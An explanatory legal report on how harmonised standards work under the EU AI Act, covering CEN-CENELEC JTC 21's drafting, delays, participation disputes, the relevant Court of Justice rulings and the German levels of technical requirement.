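# Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act and the work of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

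## How a harmonised standard becomes evidence of compliance with EU law

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The recognised bodies are CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) and ETSI (which covers telecommunications). All three are private, and companies can choose whether to follow their standards. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Publishing the reference is called citation, and its legal effect is called the presumption of conformity.

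The EU has long used this arrangement for toys, machinery and construction materials. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends it to artificial intelligence. The Act's main safety requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification, and systems that are part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. JTC 21, a joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, develops the standards for these requirements.

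### Goals in the law, methods in the standard

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives, product by product, and every Member State had to agree. In May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted the New Approach. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note, describes how directives under this approach set only the essential requirements for a product and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies, whose members are experts and business representatives.

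Gravel illustrates this division. The Construction Products Directive of 1988 required, in general terms, that building materials allow safe construction. The harmonised standard EN 13242:2002 supplied the chemical detail. Where the use calls for it, the supplier measures the gravel's total sulphur content by a test set out in another standard and declares it in one of several categories. EN 13242:2002 later gave rise to the EU Court of Justice case *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016).

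In 2008 the EU consolidated the method in the New Legislative Framework. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 set rules for accreditation and for market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on products already on sale. Decision No 768/2008/EC supplied model clauses for later product laws, including a set of alternative procedures for conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act follows this model. The provider (the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) either assesses the system itself or hires a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for the task.

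The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out how the Commission and the standards bodies work together. It defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", so harmonised standards are voluntary too.

### From the request to the Official Journal

The process begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that sets the subjects of the standards and a deadline. Before adopting it, the Commission consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. A committee of Member State representatives then votes on the draft. The standards organisation has one month to accept or refuse the request, and if it refuses, no harmonised standard will follow. Since a 2022 amendment, only delegates of the national standards bodies may make that decision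 and adopt the finished standard. This rule matters most at ETSI, where companies are members in their own right.

A technical committee of experts appointed by the national bodies then drafts the standard. The public can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on the final text. The Commission does not write the standard, but its officials can follow the work. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission listed seven of its officials as counsellors in JTC 21, who attend meetings and explain the law to the experts but cannot vote. The Commission also holds that it has no power to interfere with technical content, provided that the procedure is lawful and the text matches the essential requirements. It can therefore warn a committee that a draft is likely to be rejected, but it cannot correct the draft itself.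 Drafting is the stage at which standards run late or diverge from the law.

Once the text is final, the Commission assesses it together with the standards organisation. For AI standards, the assessment uses a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for outside assessors. A standard should be coherent with EU legislation, and it should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This last criterion suits standards for physical products better than a quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work, so the assessors presumably have to apply it with some latitude.

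In other fields, the Commission can leave this check to external consultants. For AI, it chose two units of its AI Office, the department that supervises the AI Act, with support from its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested the procedure on all the drafts that existed then, and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The argument for in-house review is that officials can find problems early, whereas outside consultants, according to the Commission, often found them only when a standard was ready for citation. One drawback, which the Commission does not discuss, is that some officials will judge texts they have spent years advising on, because the unit that supplies most of the Commission's counsellors in JTC 21 also takes part in the review.

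The assessment can also rule out an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from those of the Act.

If a standard passes, the Commission must publish its reference without delay. The Commission used to cite standards in notices in the Official Journal's C series, for communications, but now does so in decisions in the L series, for legislation. The presumption of conformity starts on the day of publication, as the Commission explained in a 2026 decision on standards in another field. If a standard falls short, the Commission can withhold citation or restrict it to part of the text.

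Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a Member State or the European Parliament can object, before or after a standard is cited, that it does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults and decides. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission can cite it, cite it with a restriction or refuse to cite it. If it has been cited, the Commission can maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation. Restricting or withdrawing a citation also requires the stricter of two committee procedures, which gives the Member States' vote more weight. A company may keep using a standard after its citation is withdrawn, but loses the presumption of conformity. Competitors, consumer groups and people harmed by a product cannot lodge a formal objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

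### When no suitable standard arrives

If this process fails, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it sets itself in an implementing act. Article 41(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, both of which must be met. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard without success, either because no organisation accepted the request or because the standards missed their deadline, did not sufficiently address fundamental rights or did not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard for the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. The second condition is more restrictive, since a committee that is late but still working can usually promise a standard before long.

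A system that meets common specifications enjoys the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a cited standard. Providers don't have to explain why they ignore a harmonised standard, but Article 41(5) requires those that depart from common specifications to justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. This makes common specifications closer to binding rules and gives industry a reason to prefer standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It considered guidance a more likely way to fill gaps in the meantime.

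### What the law presumes

The central provision is Article 40(1) of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many different purposes. If a system or model is "in conformity with harmonised standards or parts thereof" whose references have been published in the Official Journal under Regulation 1025/2012, it "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III or, for general-purpose models, with the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

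Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15) sets the requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Conformity is only "presumed", so it can be disproved. The Commission explains in its published FAQ that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. It overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". An authority can show either that the provider did not really follow the standard, so that no presumption arose, or that the system breaches the law even though the provider followed the standard. The second is harder to show, because the authority has to find fault with a product that meets a text the Commission has approved.

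The law also allows a provider to prove compliance without using the standard. This is harder, because the provider has to build the whole argument from the text of the Act and cannot know in advance whether an authority will accept it.

### A recruitment tool under EN 18286

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs for employers. Annex III lists recruitment, so the software is a high-risk AI system. The company decides to follow EN 18286:2026, which sets out how providers of AI systems should define, run and maintain a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures they use to control their own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted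 the standard on 12 July 2026 and that its citation in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect on 14 October.

Annex ZA of the standard shows what the company has gained. Such an annex matches the clauses of a harmonised standard with the legal provisions they support; the gravel standard of 2002 had one too. In EN 18286, the annex covers Article 17(1) of the AI Act and the first sentence of Article 11(1).

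Article 17(1) requires the provider to have a quality management system and lists thirteen things it must include, from test procedures to the reporting of serious incidents. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The CV company can invoke the presumption for both obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded the next part of Article 11(1) in July 2026. That part sets out what the documentation must contain and demonstrate, and the presumption does not cover it. The authority must therefore presume that the company has drawn up the documentation and kept it up to date, but it need not presume that the documentation proves anything about the software.

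The remaining paragraphs of Article 17 are not covered either. Paragraph 2 lets a provider scale its quality management to the size of its organisation without any loss of rigour, and the appropriate scale depends on each firm's circumstances. Paragraph 3 concerns providers that already run a quality system under other EU product laws, and paragraph 4 concerns financial institutions.

More important for job applicants, the annex does not cover the requirements on risk management in Article 9 or on data in Article 10. This is easy to miss because the thirteen items in Article 17(1) include procedures for data management and a risk management system. EN 18286 gives the company evidence that these procedures exist, but not that the training data represent the people who apply for jobs or that the remaining risks are acceptable. If an authority suspects that the software marks down older applicants,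 the company will have to defend its data with its own analyses. Where harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant requirements of Section 2, Article 17(1) requires the quality management system to set out how else the provider will comply.

The example also exposes a gap in the Act's drafting. Article 40(1) ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. Read literally, Article 40(1) supports the presumption for the sentence in Article 11(1) but not for Article 17(1), the main subject of the standard. The Digital Omnibus added to Article 40(2) a duty on the Commission to request further standards, which are to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The added text refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in "Sections 2 and 3".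 The legislature evidently assumed that the presumption can extend to Section 3, yet it left Article 40(1) unchanged. In practice, an authority would find it awkward to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose. If a dispute depended on this point, a court would have to choose between the wording of Article 40(1) and the legislature's apparent assumption.

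### When standards decide who does the checking

In the CV company's conformity assessment, harmonised standards affect only the burden of proof. Under Article 43(2), the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the assessment itself, whether or not it has used standards.

The rules differ for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces at a distance. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to demonstrate compliance with Section 2 may either assess the system itself or go to a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications, if it has applied the standards only in part or not at all, or if the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty applies to the restricted part. The notified body then examines the technical documentation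 and, under Annex VII, decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17.

EN 18286 would help the company in that last examination, but the company would still need the notified body because the standard covers only one sentence of Section 2. The company could choose self-assessment when cited standards exist for the rest. Each citation can therefore move part of the biometrics market from outside inspection towards self-assessment, so the quality of the Commission's review matters more for biometrics than for recruitment.

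The Digital Omnibus applies a similar rule to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the requirements of Section 2.

### What the Court of Justice has held

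James Elliott raised the question of whether a standard counts as law when private experts write it and nobody has to follow it. A builder had laid gravel from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth facility in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost the builder 1.5 million euros. The Irish High Court found that the gravel contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard.

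The Court of Justice answered that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law". It recalled that it may interpret measures of bodies outside the EU institutions if those measures implement EU law, even if they are not binding. The standard's provisions determine whether a product is presumed to comply and so has free access to the whole EU market, and Member States may not impose extra requirements on such a product. The Court also noted that the Commission starts and supervises the process and completes it with publication. It found that the standard has these legal effects even though a manufacturer may prove compliance by other means.

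The judgment limited the role of a harmonised standard in private disputes. Because the directive governed access to the market, the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how or when to prove that the gravel breached the contract. EU Law Radar likewise concludes that national law alone governs implied terms. If an employer sued the CV company over defective software, national law would probably govern the contract claim too, although the AI Act has wider aims than the old directive and the Court has not yet had to apply the reasoning to it.

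Lawyers disagree about how far the phrase "part of EU law" goes. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, took the ruling as a warning that the Court would also assess the legality of standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, likewise saw it as opening the way for courts to become more involved in standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) confines the phrase to the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. This narrower view has some basis, because the Irish court had asked about interpretation, not validity. In practice, a legal challenge is more likely to target the Commission's decision to cite a standard, which is an ordinary act of an EU institution. The Commission seems to see this risk, as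 it says it keeps improving its assessments to avoid legal challenges.

The second judgment, Public.Resource.Org (2024), makes the narrow view harder to maintain. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the standards supported EU law on toy safety and chemicals, and the Commission refused on the ground that the standards bodies held copyright in them. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal. According to the press release reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law owing to their legal effects.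 The Court thus drew a practical consequence from the phrase "part of EU law" in a case that did not involve questions from national courts.

Free access has limits. The judgment concerns the public's right to documents that the Commission holds, so a reader can claim access from the Commission but not from the body that sells the standard. Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) correctly stresses that the Court did not call copyright into question, but copyright no longer justifies refusing a request to read a cited standard.

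The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effects and is not part of EU law until it is cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts or the minutes of the committees that write them. On this reading, anyone has been able to ask to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but the JTC 21 drafts still in progress remain closed except at public enquiry. Critics object that the important choices are made before citation. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness at that earlier stage.

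## The standardisation request, the drafting committee and the delays

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request for AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The request, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, was based on the Commission's proposal for the Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, and JTC 21 worked on drafts while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law.

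The request listed ten subjects: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging (automatic recording of what a system does), transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Quality management includes post-market monitoring, in which the provider tracks how a system performs after sale.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. By then the Act was law, and the first request no longer matched its text. For both reasons, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, replaced that request. It kept the ten subjects but tied them to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the adopted Act, which limited them to high-risk systems. It gives JTC 21 no mandate for general-purpose models, although Article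 40(1) also provides for a presumption of conformity for those models.

The new deadline for the standards was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC had two months to update their work programme, so the update was due about a week before the standards. The Commission can hardly have thought this schedule realistic. The request does not expire until 28 February 2027.

Unlike most requests for product standards, this one covers fundamental rights. The standards must help to eliminate or minimise the risks that an AI system's design and development pose to health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter. CEN and CENELEC must report every three months on how the drafts comply with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection, and on how small firms and civil society took part.

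### How JTC 21 works

CEN and CENELEC consist of national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. The national bodies appoint the experts and collect the public's comments during the enquiry. DIN (2026), the German standards body, assigned the risk management draft to one of its committees and took comments on it from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

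Danish Standards runs JTC 21's secretariat, and working groups draft the standards. Working Group 1 advises on strategy and hosts a forum that checks whether the standards fit together. Working Group 2 writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A working group revises a text until its experts reach consensus, which in standardisation usually means nobody sustains a serious objection. The draft goes to enquiry only after the experts agree, and then to a formal vote.

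CEN-CENELEC describes adopting international standards, above all those of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, as one of JTC 21's main tasks. The 2025 request, however, allows an international standard only if its definitions and objectives are consistent with the Act. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 fell short on both points, although it had looked like an obvious candidate for quality management and companies outside Europe could have used the same text.

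JTC 21's risk management draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks that the organisation itself faces. This distinction matters because a company could manage its own legal and financial exposure very well and still sell software that treats job applicants unfairly. The quality management draft nevertheless includes an annex that matches its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows that international standard can reuse part of its work.

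### Why the standards are late

The delays vary widely between drafts. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards ("prEN" marks a draft), shows that the quality management draft reached public enquiry seven weeks after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows an eight-month delay for cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* and *prEN 18229-1* show delays of about fifteen months for risk management and logging. These four standards cover six of the ten subjects.

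| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 12 February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | German comment period closed 11 November 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Enquiry |
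| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Enquiry |

The Commission attributes the delays to the subject being technically complex and new. That is true, but its own choices probably contributed. It asked for standards before the law was final, and it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which would have been the quickest route to a standard on one of the ten subjects. The officials who reviewed the drafts in February 2025 also found problems with their scope and structure.

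The standards also depend on one another. The risk management draft refers to prEN 18229-1 for some of its requirements, so a provider needs both texts to apply the draft in full. A change in one can also require a change in the other.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the two organisations' technical boards, which supervise the committees, adopted in October 2025 to make the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote.

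This saves time but weakens consensus. Experts in the working groups can no longer keep a clause open until someone has answered their objection. Where CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that found a serious flaw during the enquiry could therefore see the standard published, and perhaps cited, with the flaw uncorrected. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is temporary, that they consulted the EU-funded stakeholder bodies about it, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

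EN 18286 seems to have followed the ordinary approval procedure. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The standard was published in July, about half a year before the date once forecast in the catalogue.

Providers depend most on the risk management standard, since Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. If the forecast of 30 March 2027 holds, the standard will miss the target and be published a month after the standardisation request expires. The Commission would presumably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

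### How late standards moved the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026. The European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 24 July 2026 and gave the late standards as a reason for postponement. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2026.

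The new dates leave little room for further delay. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation would come in early July. Providers would then have five months to adapt their processes and test their systems against the final text before the rules apply. Another six-month delay would recreate the situation that led to the postponement.

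The deferral also means that a private committee's pace has affected when people gain legal protection. An applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the committee had not finished the standards. This makes the committee's membership more important.

### Who sits on the committee

In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that monitors corporate lobbying, published a report on AI standardisation. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation's central claim is that a few large companies dominate the work and that the biggest technology firms are overrepresented in JTC 21.

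Outsiders cannot easily test this claim. The internal platform of CEN and CENELEC lists the experts but shows only which national body appointed each one. A representative of a large American software company may therefore appear as a delegate of an EU country. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations in May 2025, and the Commission answered that it held no such documents.

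The European Commission responds by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because "independents" may include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. The public also cannot check the response rate or the categories because the results are on the internal platform. The Commission concedes that it has no official statistics of its own.

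Even a reliable count would not measure how much each expert contributes. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a company that pays an engineer to attend all of them will usually have more influence than a charity whose volunteer attends a few.

### Barriers for civil society and small firms

The EU tries to offset this imbalance with funding. On average it gives 1.37 million euros a year to the consumer body ANEC, 833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and 366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, receives 1.65 million in project grants. The total of about 4.2 million euros has to cover standardisation in every field, from toys to machinery, so only part of it goes to AI.

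The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that this funding covers most of the four bodies' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, how the standards bodies are governed, and a lack of awareness and skills. The four bodies also regard fragmented participation at national level as a weakness. National standards bodies cast the votes, so an organisation that persuades a working group in Brussels may still have to win over delegations in many countries.

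Small AI companies have similar difficulties and must also comply with the resulting standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) drew on 23 interviews to examine the challenges that AI standards pose for providers and to make policy recommendations. Kilian heads CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association; Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck at the General Catalyst Institute. Their interest in workable standards does not invalidate the interviews, but the paper gives the industry's view, and people affected by AI systems might list different problems.

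Less powerful groups are also involved in JTC 21. SBS leads Working Group 2, which drafts three of the most important standards. ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since January 2023, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes ANEC's experts as contributors to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part. Large companies therefore do not write the standards alone, although it is plausible that they have the most resources to influence them.

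### Engineers and fundamental rights

Critics also make a more basic objection, that a private committee, however balanced, has no mandate to decide how much error society should tolerate in software that decides who gets a job interview. That is a political and legal question, unlike how to measure the sulphur in gravel, which engineers can agree on. A legal paper commissioned by Corporate Europe Observatory argues that, because the EU Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, their drafting must meet the EU's requirements for openness and participation.

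The Commission considers industry's role natural and necessary because turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It adds that the committee only works out how to meet goals that the legislature has set.

The risk management draft complicates both positions because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". JTC 21 has thus left each provider to decide how much interference with a right is too much. The company that ranks CVs would have to choose, within the limits of discrimination law, what difference in results between older and younger applicants it can accept, and justify its choice.

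An informative (non-binding) annex gives guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The engineers have not settled the question of rights, although critics feared they would, and the legislature has not settled it in enough detail for the company to know the answer. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, an authority that disagrees with the company's threshold will have to contest a decision that the standard requires the company to make.

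### The Commission's reply and the Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). In its reply, the Commission relied mainly on its own supervision, pointing to its observers in JTC 21, its review of all the drafts in February 2025 and its power to refuse citation.

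The review came early enough for the experts to correct their drafts, but the Commission's power to refuse citation becomes less useful as the deadline approaches. If the Commission rejects the risk management standard in mid-2027, companies will have to comply with the high-risk rules without it, and the Commission will come under pressure either to accept a flawed text or to postpone the rules again. The Commission could adopt common specifications instead, but it would need time to write them.

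Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed that JTC 21 follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with public affiliations, published minutes and a balanced membership. The Commission rejected this, arguing that the rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rules, but it does not apply to disclosure, because a committee can name an expert's employer without excluding the expert. The Commission's concern about publishing working documents was instead the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

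CEN and CENELEC say they have done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other standards. JTC 21 has its own website, and ETUC coordinates a newsletter with around 500 subscribers. The website and newsletter help people follow the work but do not show which expert proposed a clause or who employs that expert.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless stressed that procedures for measures so important to EU law should be transparent, and suggested that the Commission use the means available to it to encourage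 the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

The decision sides with the Commission on whether its conduct was legal and with the Observatory on the direction of reform. It cannot bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit, so its effect depends on the Commission. The Commission has some leverage because it funds much of civil society's participation and sets the reporting duties in each standardisation request. If it has to renew the AI request in early 2027, it could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations in their reports.

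EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed wider changes to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation. These aims can conflict. In the October 2025 package, the quickest way to finish a late draft was to give it to a small group of experts who were already involved.

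## Whether a harmonised standard records the state of the art

A standard that takes years to agree may describe methods that the best engineers have already replaced. German law has three terms for how advanced a required method must be, in ascending order of strictness: the recognised rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology.

### The three levels of the Kalkar decision

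The distinction goes back to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities had issued a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that existing scientific knowledge and technology made necessary. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court disagreed, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back technical development and the protection of fundamental rights, whereas an open phrase lets authorities demand more as knowledge grows.

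The court compared "the state of science and technology" with two weaker phrases. Where a law refers to recognised rules of technology, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think. This is easy to establish, but the court noted that such rules lag behind technology. A law that refers to the state of the art avoids this drawback because a method no longer needs general recognition or confirmation in practice, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts. A law that refers to the state of science and technology requires precautions based on the latest scientific knowledge, even if they are not yet feasible. If nobody can yet build a necessary precaution, the authority must refuse the licence.

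Fuller definitions appear in *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in the German gas and water trade journal *energie | wasser-praxis*. These definitions also differ in whose opinion counts and how much weight they give to cost.

An AI safeguard can show the difference. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans the sale of image generators that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Suppose a provider, like most of its competitors, rejects every request that contains a blocked word, and this has worked well against ordinary requests. The leading providers also run a classifier over each finished image, which catches intimate images that users obtain by rewording their requests. Researchers have shown how to remove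 the ability to produce such images from the model, and leading scientists consider this necessary, but no company has yet tried it in a product.

| Level | Whose opinion counts | Weight of cost | Blocked list alone | Blocked list and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised rules of technology | Experts, users, consumers and public authorities | Considered | Passes | Passes |
| State of the art | Leading experts | Secondary in some areas | Fails | Passes |
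| State of science and technology | Leading experts in science and technology, using the newest defensible findings | None where there is a danger to avert | Fails | Fails |

The Omnibus treats safeguards as adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. It does not define that phrase, and nothing suggests that the legislature meant the German middle level.

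### Do harmonised standards sit at the lowest level?

According to energie | wasser-praxis, private standards bodies mostly write rules at the lowest of the three levels, while public committees or the authorities usually deal with the two higher ones. This is plausible because a draft standard needs consensus. If only the market leaders can apply a method, other firms have a reason to object and the means to do so.

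ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international vocabulary of standardisation, which Europe has adopted as EN 45020, supports the same conclusion. Under a note in the Guide, a technical document that the interested parties have prepared through consultation and consensus is presumed to be an "acknowledged rule of technology" when it is approved. That term sounds very much like the lowest German level.

However, the Guide's term does not exactly match the German one. The Guide defines an acknowledged rule of technology as a provision that a majority of representative experts acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art. German law, by contrast, treats recognised rules and the state of the art as different levels, and a method can remain a recognised rule long after the leading firms have adopted newer ones. The note therefore cannot prove that a standard belongs on the lowest German level.

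Under German case law, standards do not necessarily reach even that level. In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice held that DIN standards are private technical rules that serve as recommendations, and that they may reflect the recognised rules of technology or fall behind them. The ruling is compatible with the Guide, whose presumption applies only at the time of approval.

A further difficulty for AI standards is that recognised rules must normally have been proven in practice, or the people concerned must expect them to be before long. EN 18286, the quality management standard and so far the only one cited for the AI Act, was new in July 2026, and no provider had years of experience with it. It can therefore reach the lowest level only if the people concerned expect it to be proven soon. Consensus does tend to produce harmonised standards at this level, but a particular standard's level depends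 on the method and the date, and cannot be determined from its label alone.

### What "generally acknowledged" adds

Article 8(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to comply with Section 2, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI. The German text has "allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik", which combines the adjective from the lowest level of technical requirement in German law with the noun from the middle level. To a German lawyer this is almost a contradiction, because the Constitutional Court had distinguished the state of the art from the lowest level by not requiring general recognition.

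In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. The definition follows ISO/IEC Guide 2 almost word for word, except that it adds acceptance as good practice. Under the request, the term does not necessarily include research that is still experimental, so standards do not have to reflect the state of science and technology, at least in general.

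Whether "generally acknowledged" lowers the state of the art to the lowest German level depends on what people have to acknowledge. If most companies must already use a method, the phrase means little more than recognised rules of technology. If experts only have to agree that the method works, a technique that only a few leading firms use can qualify, which is close to the German middle level. The second reading seems better because "good practice" refers to a method's quality rather than how many companies use it, and because the Act aims at a high level of protection. German categories do not bind the EU courts in any case.

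The need for evidence will still lower what "generally acknowledged state of the art" requires in practice. An authority that faults a provider for not using a newer method has to show that experts generally accept the method, and the easiest way to do so is to point to a standard that contains it. If JTC 21's standards omit the method, the provider can reply that the committee would have included it if it were generally acknowledged.

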